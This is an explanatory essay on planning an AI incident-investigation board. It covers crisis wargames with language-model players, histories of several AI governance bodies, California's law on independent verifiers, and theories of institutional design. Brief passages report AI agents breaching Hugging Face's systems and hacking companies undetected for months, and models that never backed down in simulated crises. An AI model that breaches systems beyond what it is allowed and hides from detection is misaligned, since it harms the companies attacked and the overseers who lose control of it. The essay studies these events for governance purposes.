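Researchers can repeat such games with one detail changed, which is hard to do when the players are ministers. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 in scenarios without a deadline and lost all three in scenarios with one. If every game were a coin toss, a complete reversal in either direction would occur about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶ = 1/32). The deadline may have mattered, but the scenarios also differed in other ways. A stronger test would run the same crisis many times with and without a deadline.

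These results describe how three models played, and newer models may play differently. Human leaders have backed down in crises, but none of the models did. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. He argues that AI simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Planners would have no such patterns for people dealing with an untested institution.

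AI can also act as referee. In a geopolitical game from Contrary Research, five teams submit their decisions privately and an AI game master works out what happens next. This addresses a common complaint, made by a commenter on *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, that the results of such games depend on rulings a game master improvises in a hurry. An AI referee has more time to consider every move, but its rulings may be no more accurate. If it is only guessing how a court would treat the incident board, players can't learn from it how a court would actually rule.

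Planners can avoid much of this problem by using AI players to search for faults rather than to predict behaviour. They could give a model the board's draft charter, have it play a developer's lawyer, and ask it to find lawful ways of withholding the logs for a year. After a thousand attempts, human lawyers could examine the best ten. The model doesn't need to behave like a typical lawyer for this, because a real company could exploit a genuine loophole no matter who found it.

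### Playing without real costs or authority

The main objection to rehearsals is that the players face no real consequences. Someone playing a chief executive can hand over damaging records without risking a lawsuit or a fall in the share price. Someone playing the board's chair has no real power to give orders, and no minister will cut the board's budget after an embarrassing report. Players may cooperate too easily because they want a pleasant afternoon, or take risks they would never take at work.

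Players in an exercise don't face the real consequences of their decisions, which is a good reason to distrust how often they make a given choice. If developers hand over the logs in nine out of ten exercises, planners should not assume that developers would do so in nine out of ten real cases. Running more exercises would not solve the problem, since all of them would lack those consequences.

But rehearsals can also expose problems that do not depend on how much the players care. The agency in the violet-teaming workshop lacked a legal power, and higher stakes for the players would not have changed that. The chemical inspectors in the 2002 scenario could not all fit on the first day's flights. A tabletop exercise for the incident board might similarly show that nobody can order a cloud company to preserve records at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

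A failure among cooperative players is usually more informative than a success. If investigators cannot explain an accident when the company gives them everything they ask for, they are unlikely to do better when a company resists. If they can explain it, planners still don't know whether they could do so without the company's help. Players may also fail because they are inexperienced or the scenario is unrealistic, so planners should check why the players failed before rewriting the charter.

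The planners can also put real money at stake. They could hire a law firm to play the developer in a mock investigation and pay it a $20,000 bonus if it lawfully keeps the logs from the board for 30 days. The firm would have a reason to search for weak clauses instead of helping the exercise along. A large developer might spend far more than that on a real case, so if the firm succeeds, the planners should expect a real delay of at least 30 days.

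## How did real AI governance bodies come into being?

Seismologists practised for more than a decade before diplomats finished negotiating the nuclear test ban. Governments have founded AI bodies with much less preparation. Four of these bodies were founded in quite different ways: the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), in which states run joint AI projects; the UK AI Security Institute; the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

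| Body | First proposal | Founding decision | Start of work | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | December 2018, as an international panel | June 2020 | June 2020 | July 2024: joins forces with the OECD's AI work |
| UK institute | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2023 | Summer 2023, as a taskforce | February 2025: "Safety" in its name becomes "Security" |
| US institute | November 2023 | November 2023 | February 2024, with its first director | June 2025: becomes CAISI |
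| UN panel | December 2023, by an advisory body | August 2025 | March 2026 | None so far; a review is possible from September 2027 |

The two national institutes started work within about three months of first being announced, while the two international bodies took about 18 and 26 months. The incident board's timetable is 21 months, longer than the institutes', but the institutes had no power to compel companies, so they did not have to wait for a statute.

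### A panel that became a partnership

The Global Partnership on AI began as a French and Canadian plan for a panel modeled on the IPCC, made possible by Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau. The United States objected to the plan, fearing heavy regulation, and joined only weeks before the launch. Little of the IPCC model survived the negotiations, and the 15 founding members launched a partnership for applied projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work.

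This history also explains why sources give different starting dates for GPAI. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) dates it to 2018, when France and Canada announced their panel. *Advancing human-centric AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, dates it to 2019, when it took its present name.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had worked on AI policy since 2016. According to the article, this work and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) were "aligned in purpose, but not yet integrated" until they merged in 2024. GPAI is now the name of a joint partnership hosted at the OECD, with expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. A planner in 2018 might have asked whether the OECD could do the work from the start. However, India, which chaired GPAI at the time of the merger, is not an OECD member and might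 have had less of a voice under that arrangement.

### Two institutes announced within a week

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. In June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned about the race to build very powerful AI, to lead the taskforce. That month the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposed a national AI safety laboratory called Sentinel. Britain later built something similar, but the taskforce already existed when the institute made its proposal.

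In late October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. The government's founding paper gave the institute three tasks: testing advanced AI systems, researching their safety, and sharing information. It also stated that the institute was not a regulator. The taskforce had served as a kind of pilot, much like the incident board's interim team, because its staff had already worked on these problems for several months.

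The US Commerce Department announced its own institute within a week of Sunak's speech and placed it inside NIST, which already wrote technical standards and had published a framework for managing AI risks. The institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Congress never set its mandate in law, so in June 2025 a new commerce secretary could rename it CAISI and change its priorities without a vote. CAISI became the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on national security and foreign AI systems. It also had leadership troubles in November 2026.

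Wallsten, in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, writes that the American institute "was dismantled and repurposed in less than 2 years", and concludes that bodies housed in government are politically fragile. Britain also changed governments, in July 2024, but the new Labour government kept its institute. Labour renamed the institute in February 2025 and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security, but it was still publishing tests of leading models in December 2026. What happens to a government institute after an election therefore depends on what the winners want.

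Wallsten's alternative is an independent research institution with about 14 resident scholars, a budget of $12 million a year and an endowment that its donors could not take back. If it spent 4% of the endowment each year, it would need $300 million to start. It would study companies' incentives and whether safety rules constrain them. This work would not require access to the companies' models, which makes independence easier, but the institution could not replace a body whose main job is to test those models.

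### Summits without a secretariat

Britain launched its institute at an AI summit at Bletchley Park. That summit became the first in an unplanned series, followed by Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. Each host chose the guests and the agenda, and no permanent office kept records or checked whether participants had done what they promised.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) think this improvisation helped at first. A government that could shape a summit to suit itself had a reason to commit its leader's time and prestige to it. The regular dates also created deadlines. In Seoul, for example, companies promised to present frameworks for managing risk by the time of the Paris summit.

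But the arrangement depended on each host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly, and later hosts might know less about advanced AI than Britain did. Velasco and colleagues therefore compared three to four options for each of five parts of the design: the host, the secretariat, the participants, the agenda and the frequency. They recommended:

- annual summits, with technical and ministerial meetings in between
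- a small permanent staff, joined each year by a team from the host country
- hosts chosen two years ahead, through bids within a region whose turn it is
- an agenda based on a multi-year roadmap that past, present and future hosts help to maintain
- a core track on governing advanced AI, and a second, more open track on its public benefits

The core track might have 16 members, including China, the United States and the European Union, with leading AI companies taking part, perhaps as observers. According to the memo, the main risk is that governments, whose interest made the series work, may lose that interest in a summit they can no longer shape.

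The designers worked in an unusual order, because they could study two completed summits before comparing options. They also held a workshop with people who had organised those summits. However, some contributors had a stake in the answer. Henry de Zoete, one of the main authors, had advised Sunak on AI at the time of Bletchley, and two other contributors worked at Google DeepMind, which would be an obvious candidate for a seat in the core track. The memo also counts the British and American institutes among the summits' early achievements, which is generous in Britain's case because the government had announced the taskforce before it announced the summit.

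India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. Its theme was much broader than Bletchley's, so the focus of the series still depended on the host.

### A plan for the UN and the panel that followed

Scientific assessment is a better test of planning, because a group of experts published a detailed plan before governments had settled the design. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how the world might reach scientific agreement about AI's risks. Britain had already commissioned an international report on the safety of advanced AI, led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but the report's mandate lasted only a year. Meanwhile, drafts of a UN agreement called the Global Digital Compact proposed a scientific panel.

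Pouget and colleagues, who wrote up the discussion, argued that no single body could do everything. Including every country gives a report political weight but slows it down. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes it rigorous but leaves out the newest evidence, much of which AI companies hold privately. They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report over several years, with governments closely involved. The IPCC works this way, with 195 states approving its summary line by line. Independent scientists at another organisation would write an annual report on advanced AI alone.

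Three possible hosts for the annual report were compared. A network of national AI safety institutes would have technical knowledge but few member countries. The OECD had the strongest record of producing such reports, but China was unlikely to become an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive and independent but often raised money one project at a time.

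| Question | The 2024 plan | What existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the UN report? | Scientists and governments together | 40 experts, without UN review or approval |
| How often does it appear? | Once every several years | Every year, with shorter briefs in between |
| What does it cover? | A broad range of risks and benefits | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military |
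| Is there a separate report on advanced AI? | Yes, every year, with a permanent host | Yes; Bengio's group published a second edition in February 2026, with the UK institute still providing support |
| What connects the two? | A formal agreement, or shared staff and advisers | Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other |

Much of the plan came about, but perhaps not because of the workshop. The draft compact had already proposed annual assessments, and Britain's report already existed. The UN did not follow the experts' advice to switch to a slower report that governments would help write. The panel did cover benefits as well as risks, as the experts had recommended. But governments might well have insisted on this anyway, since the experts had observed that many countries cared at least as much about the benefits.

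The plan called for close government involvement, but countries disagreed over it. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was on the losing side, but the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) supports his account of the outcome. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and nothing in the resolution lets governments approve their findings.

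Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel to a different source, a recommendation by the secretary-general's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Governments accepted the idea in September 2024 as part of the compact. Several months of negotiations over the details followed, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025.

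That consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States, which has the most leading AI companies, asked for a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote.

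Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific UN process might fail to win political legitimacy. The American vote seems to support them, but the United States had announced a month earlier that it was leaving the IPCC, where governments do approve the text. So adopting the IPCC's procedures would probably not have won American support.

Their other fear was that a scientist-led UN process would dilute the discussion of AI's risks. This has not happened so far. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before a UN conference in Geneva (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Its first short brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), came out in September and examined how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating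 had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So the panel was doing some of what the 2024 plan had assigned to the separate, faster report.

It was also doing some of what the incident board would do, but with far weaker powers. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it has no right under the resolution to demand a company's logs.

Several parts of the panel's design were still unsettled when it began. According to Oweke's article, governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should set its own rules. They gave the panel no new UN budget, only existing resources and voluntary contributions. They also did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone. By September 2026 that office was coordinating it, with staff from other UN agencies.

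The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it does not define which conflicts would disqualify them. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed companies it assessed. A published rule on which ties require a member to step aside from a particular brief would have been easy to write in 2025 but might have been hard to negotiate, since many of the people who understand advanced AI best have worked for the companies that build it.

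### What four survivors can tell planners

All four bodies began inside an existing organisation or later joined one (the OECD, a British ministry, NIST and the UN). Individual leaders and sudden public attention to AI strongly influenced when each one started. Earlier blueprints shaped what each would do, though GPAI's founders abandoned most of theirs. The lesson for the incident board's planners is to have a draft ready and know which existing body could host the board, because the chance to create it may come with little notice.

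Four cases cannot show how much the drafts mattered, and they are also easy to find because they succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts held meetings on 40 proposed bodies and governments founded three of them, while governments founded one of ten bodies proposed without such a meeting. Three of the four successes would have had expert meetings behind them, even though the success rate would be 7.5% with a meeting and 10% without. To compare the real rates, a researcher would need a list of failed proposals, but few people publish reports on them.

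We also cannot know what would have happened in 2024 without the Carnegie and Oxford workshop. It took place under the Chatham House Rule, and a participant may have persuaded a diplomat of something that no document records. People's roles are sometimes easier to trace than the spread of ideas. Bengio led the British-backed report, co-signed the Oxford memo on the summits and now co-chairs the UN panel. Robert Trager helped convene the 2024 workshop and was the senior author of the Oxford memo. They may have carried lessons from one effort to the next, but their involvement does not show which lessons other people accepted.

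One way to reduce the problem of survivors is to follow a proposal forwards from an early version and note what legislators removed.

### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that checks AI systems under public authorisation. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. Competition is supposed to attract experts whom a government could not afford and to reward better methods of oversight. It could also reward leniency, so the government has to watch the private regulators and revoke the licences of those that let companies off too easily. (The hackathon's Evals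 for Evals team worried about much the same thing.)

Fathom, the non-profit behind the Ashby Workshops, became the main campaigner for IVOs. It proposed a California bill, SB 813, and lobbied for it. The 2026 workshops also recommended IVOs and may have won the idea new supporters, but they did not produce it. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* shows that Senator Jerry McNerney had introduced the bill in February 2025.

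The bill changed a great deal on the way.

| Version | Who would authorise the private bodies? | What would a developer gain from a check? |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | The state's attorney general | A defence against some lawsuits over harm |
| January 2026 | A new AI standards and safety commission | No automatic defence |
| Law of September 2026 | An existing state agency | Evidence that a court may consider |

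The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source and describes the January version, which would have created a new commission. The Senate passed that version by 31 votes to 7. The Assembly then amended the bill to give the work to the existing Government Operations Agency instead, and the Senate accepted the amendments by 37 to 0. Some senators may have found the bill easier to support without a new public body, but alarm about AI had also grown in the meantime, so it is impossible to tell from the votes alone which change mattered.

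The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, leaves out the compulsory part of Clark and Hadfield's scheme, so no developer has to hire an IVO. The agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO, including technical expertise, and procedures for suspending those that fail. An IVO may charge the company it checks market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. That rule prevents the most obvious kind of bribe, but an IVO that earns $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years could still lose $10 million by writing a harsh report.

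The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the law as carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI. But a Senate committee had approved an earlier version of the bill in April 2025, before the panel published its final report in June. The report probably made the bill easier to defend rather than prompting it.

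Other attempts to require outside checks had already failed in California. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required audits. The legislature then removed independent audits from its 2025 law on advanced AI, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes. Illinois went further in July 2026, passing a law that requires annual third-party audits of major developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

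Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 and issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) nine days later. The order cites AI agents that had defeated security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It brought forward the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. Newsom also asked officials whether the state could require verifiers to work inside AI laboratories, check companies' safety reports and test an emergency "kill switch". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before.

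In their November report, the officials recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during the training, development and use of AI models. They also wanted the state to have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI systems that design their own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists Hadfield, who had written the paper with Clark seven years earlier, among the four experts who advised on the report.

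In October, Fathom had already launched a council of former governors, national security leaders and AI experts to campaign for independent oversight. Fathom (2026) announced that California's report reflected many of its recommendations. That is plausible, given its role in SB 813, but a campaign group has a strong incentive to claim credit. Its recommendations were already public when Newsom neither vetoed nor required anything, and the compulsory version gained ground only after the incidents.

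Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, called the report "a detailed roadmap", according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Neither of the two bills in Congress that rely on independent verifiers had become law by early December.

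California therefore began planning for 2027 with a law on who may call themselves an IVO, but with no published criteria and no requirement that developers hire an IVO. The first useful evidence will come after May 2027, when planners can see how many qualified organisations apply, who pays them, and whether a developer that receives a bad report switches to another IVO.

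## Why might a carefully designed institution not work as planned?

Much of what an institution achieves depends on how others react to it, which its designers can influence but not control. For example, California's officials can write the criteria for verifiers, but they cannot decide how developers will react to a bad report.

### The case for rational design

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) are fairly confident in institutional designers. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, they argue that states create international institutions to further their own goals and choose each feature to suit the problem they face. They study five features: who may join, which issues the rules cover, how much of the work a central body does, who controls decisions, and how flexible the rules are. They use game theory to derive 16 conjectures that link these features to common obstacles,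 such as the temptation to cheat. One conjecture is that states build more flexibility into an agreement when they know less about its consequences.

Eight case studies tested the conjectures on subjects from air travel to the treatment of prisoners of war. In *Rational Design* (2001), the project's concluding article, Koremenos and colleagues report that nearly 70% of the findings strongly supported the conjectures and about 11% strongly contradicted them. They had expected states to restrict membership when cheating was tempting, but all three studies that examined this found otherwise. A country downstream of a polluter gains nothing by keeping the polluter out of a river treaty, and may have to pay it to join. Similarly, a network of incident boards that excluded countries suspected of hiding accidents would lose the evidence it most needed.

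The percentages make these results look more useful to planners than they are. The project's contributors focused on the conjectures most relevant to their own cases. They also set out to explain why states had chosen certain designs, and Koremenos and colleagues deliberately did not examine how well those designs worked. In a footnote to the opening article, Koremenos and colleagues concede that many attempts at design fail because states misread their circumstances, misjudge how others will respond or simply make mistakes.

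### Why results depart from the designers' aims

The political scientist Paul Pierson examined such failures in *The Limits of Design*, an essay first published in 2000. He warns against assuming that somebody intended an institution's useful effects. Its founders may have chosen its form because it seemed proper for a modern government, with little thought about whether it would work. They may also have cared mainly about the next election. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, refused to use up political support on a pension problem that would arrive in 2010. The incident board's sponsoring minister might similarly care much more about opening the board before the next election than about the quality of its later reports.

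Even founders who think decades ahead can get the opposite of what they wanted. Canada's founders wanted a strong central government, partly because they blamed American decentralisation for the bloodiness of the Civil War. They left the provinces in charge of matters that seemed minor at the time. Those matters became very important as governments took on social policy and economic management, and Canada is now much less centralised than the United States. The American founders had state legislatures appoint senators so that the Senate would represent the states. The legislatures gradually lost control of the senators, and an early twentieth-century constitutional amendment let voters elect them directly.

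Pierson thinks political institutions are less likely than businesses to correct such mistakes quickly. A firm with a bad product loses customers to its rivals, whereas a public body usually has no rival, pursues several goals at once and may not see the results of its decisions for years. People also tend to accept evidence that fits their political beliefs and filter out the rest. Even when they agree that a rule has failed, they may need several institutions to consent to changing it.

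Pierson treats rational design as a hypothesis that is more plausible when founders care about long-term effects and can foresee them, or when learning or competition later eliminates bad designs. The incident board would only partly meet these conditions. It could learn whether hospitals that followed its advice had the same accident again, but no second board would compete with it.

In *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001), Alexander Wendt argues that making institutions is about the future, unlike explaining them, which is about the past. Designers need to know which arrangements are effective and which values to pursue, and they can't learn either from a theory of why states made their earlier choices.

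Koremenos and colleagues agree that both kinds of knowledge are needed, but reply that nobody can test a theory against choices that states have yet to make. Many new problems also resemble old ones. They point to the US Constitution, whose framers did not foresee the modern country but provided ways to interpret and amend the text. The Constitution is a good example of adaptability but a weaker one of design, since it also created the Senate that Pierson describes, and it has lasted partly because later generations stopped using it as its framers intended.

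### Three kinds of ignorance

The usefulness of past experience depends on what the planners want to know. Research could already supply some of the facts they lack. Others will not exist until people respond to an institution with real power. The rest depend on changes in the world that the institution will govern.

| What planners do not know | Example for the incident board | What helps |
|---|---|---|
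| Present facts | How long do hospitals keep the logs of their AI systems? | Interviews, legal research and the records of existing investigators, with a Delphi survey where there are no records |
| Behaviour under real power | Will companies report accidents when the findings could embarrass them? | Mock investigations with paid opponents, then a pilot with legal powers in one sector |
| Changes in the world | Will groups of AI agents cause accidents that no single company could have prevented? | Scenarios and stress tests to find weak points, then signposts and rules that somebody can revise |

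The methods in the bottom row help planners build an institution that can cope with being wrong, though they do little to reduce the ignorance itself.

A single number can involve all three kinds. Suppose researchers search court files, insurance claims and hospital records and find 40 incidents last year that would have met the board's definition of "serious". If companies report only 60% of such incidents, the board will receive 24 cases. If the use of AI then doubles and nothing else changes, it will receive 48. Researchers can count the incidents before anyone drafts a bill. A pilot with legal powers would give some idea of the reporting rate, but the growth in AI use has to be forecast. A panel asked only for "the caseload" combines all three in one guess, so the planners would do better to ask about each separately and spend their research money on counting incidents.

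### How companies and states adapt

The second kind of ignorance is particularly awkward because the people planners want to study will read the rules and may adapt to them. The board's drafters wrote the two rules below to get more information, but each gives companies a new reason to produce less. The draft charter covers losses above $10 million, so a company that has lost $10.4 million has a reason to value the loss at $9.9 million. The second draft requires companies to preserve their records from the day they learn of an incident, so a cautious company might arrange to learn of incidents late, for example by switching off an internal alert. It might also have its lawyers run every internal inquiry and then argue that the results are confidential legal advice.

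Some companies go further and break the law. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. The company's engineers could design this software because the regulators used a precise standard and a repeatable test.

Adaptation can also serve the board's purpose, as when a developer fixes a dangerous fault or keeps better records to avoid an investigation. Planners can list the possible responses in advance but can't easily tell which will be common.

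A voluntary pilot may be misleading, partly because it is artificial, as role-play is, and partly because developers who hope to avoid a law have a reason to cooperate fully while it runs. They might behave differently once the law had passed or the threat of one had gone away. A pilot would be more informative if the board had a legal right to records, even in one sector. An auditor could then examine a random sample of hospitals. If the auditor found 50 serious incidents and the hospitals had reported 30 of them, the reporting rate would be 60%, and the board could watch whether it rose or fell as hospitals got used to the rules.

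States adapt as well, often by choosing a different institution. The UN already had a World Intellectual Property Organization when the countries with the most patents took the issue to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where enforcement was stronger. A government that disliked an international board's findings could turn to a body more likely to agree with it.

Koremenos and colleagues also point out that a rule lasts only if the people who must apply it have reason to do so. Under world trade rules, a country that wins a dispute has to impose the penalty itself and bear the cost. Suppose a network of national incident boards worked the same way, and one member withheld the logs of its most valuable AI company. The other members would have to decide whether one accident report was worth a quarrel with an ally. For each rule, planners can ask who would have to apply it and what they would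 lose by doing so.

### What carries over from nuclear energy?

Planners often try to fill such gaps by studying an older institution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, but most of these also stress its limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules. Companies lead AI development, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and no event has united governments about AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons.

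The comparison with the IAEA works best for one part of the agency's job, keeping track of dangerous material. Several of the works propose doing the same for advanced AI chips.

| Question | Nuclear material | AI chips | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, it is physical and hard to make | Yes, and few companies can supply it | Mostly |
| Can they find a hidden stock? | Radiation may give it away | Chips are not radioactive | Only in part |
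| Can someone copy the product? | No, every bomb needs more material | Yes, anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it | No |
| How much is dangerous? | The amount changes little over time | The amount falls as training methods improve | No |

The last difference would cause problems for a planner who copied the IAEA's methods faithfully. If better training methods halved the computing power needed for a dangerous model every year, a limit set correctly today would be eight times too high in three years. An AI inspectorate could use the IAEA's counting methods, but it would also need rules for protecting trained models and someone with the authority to lower the limit.

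Similar problems arise with CERN and the IPCC. CERN shows that governments can share the cost of equipment that none of them wants to buy alone, which is also the attraction of a joint AI laboratory. But CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the organisation to make its results generally available. A joint laboratory with that rule might have to publish models that its members considered too dangerous to release. An AI panel could copy the IPCC's separation of evidence from policy advice more easily than its reliance on published research. The Carnegie and Oxford workshop noted that published research leaves out what AI companies keep private.

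A country that leads in AI should expect others to suspect that any institution it designs is meant to lock in its dominance. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the works Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Chips are different from uranium, but Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ, because it can supply concepts, show what to avoid and make bold proposals easier to discuss.

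This defence is reasonable, but the way Hatz selected the works favours it. The review leaves out works that make no recommendations or do not engage closely with a nuclear case, so it may miss critics who think the comparison is not worth making. It records the lessons scholars drew, but cannot show whether anyone who followed them built a better institution.

The safety rules of nuclear power stations may be a better guide for the national incident board than the IAEA is. Ortega, another author in the review, studied how the nuclear power and aviation industries learn from accidents, and recommends that AI developers decide in advance which kinds of events they must report.

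### Copying the form without the ability

Even a well-chosen model can fail if planners copy only its visible features. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2013), in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, call this isomorphic mimicry, in which governments "change what they look like, not what they do". They write about reform in developing countries, where many projects transplant "best practice" from elsewhere and fail to improve performance.

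A government could copy the world's best accident board within a year. It could translate the charter, appoint a chair and publish well-produced reports, and still employ nobody who can work out why an AI agent sent $15 million to the wrong accounts. In a 2012 version of the paper, Andrews and colleagues argue that such organisations often keep receiving money and legitimacy without performing any better, which weakens the pressure to improve. They call the result a capability trap. The copied board would waste money and also make reform harder, because a minister who proposed a better board would have to explain what was wrong with the present one.

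Their alternative, problem-driven iterative adaptation, has four parts. Reformers begin with a problem that local people have chosen as important. They encourage staff to experiment instead of making them carry out a fixed design. They check results quickly, without waiting for a formal evaluation at the end. They involve a wide range of people so that the reform is workable and has support.

For the incident board, the problem might be that hospitals cannot tell why their scanning systems miss tumours. The interim team could try three ways of investigating at different hospitals: reading the logs, running old scans through the system again, and interviewing the staff who use it. After six weeks, the team would compare the results, drop the least useful method and try the other two on a harder case. The eventual statute would then include only procedures that somebody in the country had already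 carried out.

This resembles design thinking, but the testing continues after the organisation starts work, and the people who do the job run the tests. It suits frequent, moderate problems best, such as missed tumours that a medical team sees every month and can learn from. A board cannot learn by trial and error how to handle an accident that happens once in 20 years and kills thousands. The method is also harder to use with legal powers. An investigator can try different ways of reading a log, but if two companies are treated differently as an experiment, both might sue.

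### What do trial periods and reviews cost?

If a first design is likely to be wrong, its designers can make it easier to change, though each way of doing so has drawbacks. They can give the institution a limited first mandate, schedule reviews, set an expiry date for its powers, or let somebody revise the rules without a new statute.

The board's first mandate might limit it to investigating hospitals for two years. Its early mistakes would affect only one sector, and its staff would gain experience before they faced the largest AI companies. But if parliament took another year to extend the mandate, every other sector would go without a board for three years. If those sectors together had a 10% chance of a disastrous accident each year, the chance of at least one before the extension would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Starting small makes much less sense when the first failure could be severe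 than when early failures are minor and instructive. The planners could instead cover every sector from the start but limit the board's powers, for example by letting it secure records but not compel testimony.

The one-page draft already includes a review after five years. Reviews give critics a fair chance to point out faults, but they also reopen old bargains. Koremenos and colleagues note that some members of an institution can use an opportunity for change to exploit the others, and that this risk depends partly on who controls the institution's decisions. Three developers with billions of dollars at stake would send lawyers to the board's review, while the people whom AI will injure in the following five years would have no one there because they do not yet know they will be injured. If the developers won one small concession at each review, the board could become ineffective after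 four or five reviews without parliament ever voting to weaken it. A public auditor could make this harder by setting the review's questions in advance and publishing the evidence before the lobbying starts.

An expiry clause goes further because the board would close if politicians could not agree. Its supporters would need a majority to keep it, whereas opponents of a permanent board need a majority to abolish it. International commodity agreements often lapse after five to seven years unless their members renegotiate them. The clause would be a good defence against a capability trap, since a hollow organisation would have to justify itself regularly, but it would also endanger a good organisation. If the board had an 85% chance of surviving each five-yearly vote, its chance of surviving three would be 0.85³, or about 61%. In the last year before a vote, skilled investigators might look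 for safer jobs, and a company under investigation would have an extra reason to delay.

Letting the board revise its rules is the most direct way to deal with a changing world. If the board could adjust the definition of a serious incident, it could add a new kind of near miss within weeks. But companies need some stability to set up their reporting systems, and a board that defines its own task may expand it to win a bigger budget, or shrink it under pressure from a minister. Parliament could limit this power, for example by letting the board change the loss threshold once a year, but only within a range of $5 million to $20 million.

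Koremenos and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as a paradox. People can plan around an institution because it is hard to change, but the same rigidity lets it drift from the problems it was meant to solve, and pressure builds until it becomes unstable. Their project offers limited help in finding the right balance. All five case studies that examined the question found that states build in more flexibility when they are less certain about the world. This is evidence of what negotiators choose, but it does not establish that flexible institutions perform better.

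The planners could set expiry dates for individual powers, rather than for the whole board, according to how much harm a gap in each power would do. The duty to preserve records and the power to issue a same-day warning would apply to every sector from the first day and never expire. The disputed power to compel testimony could lapse after four years unless parliament renewed it. If parliament did not renew it, the country would still have the board, its staff and the logs.

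## Does it matter who takes part in the design?

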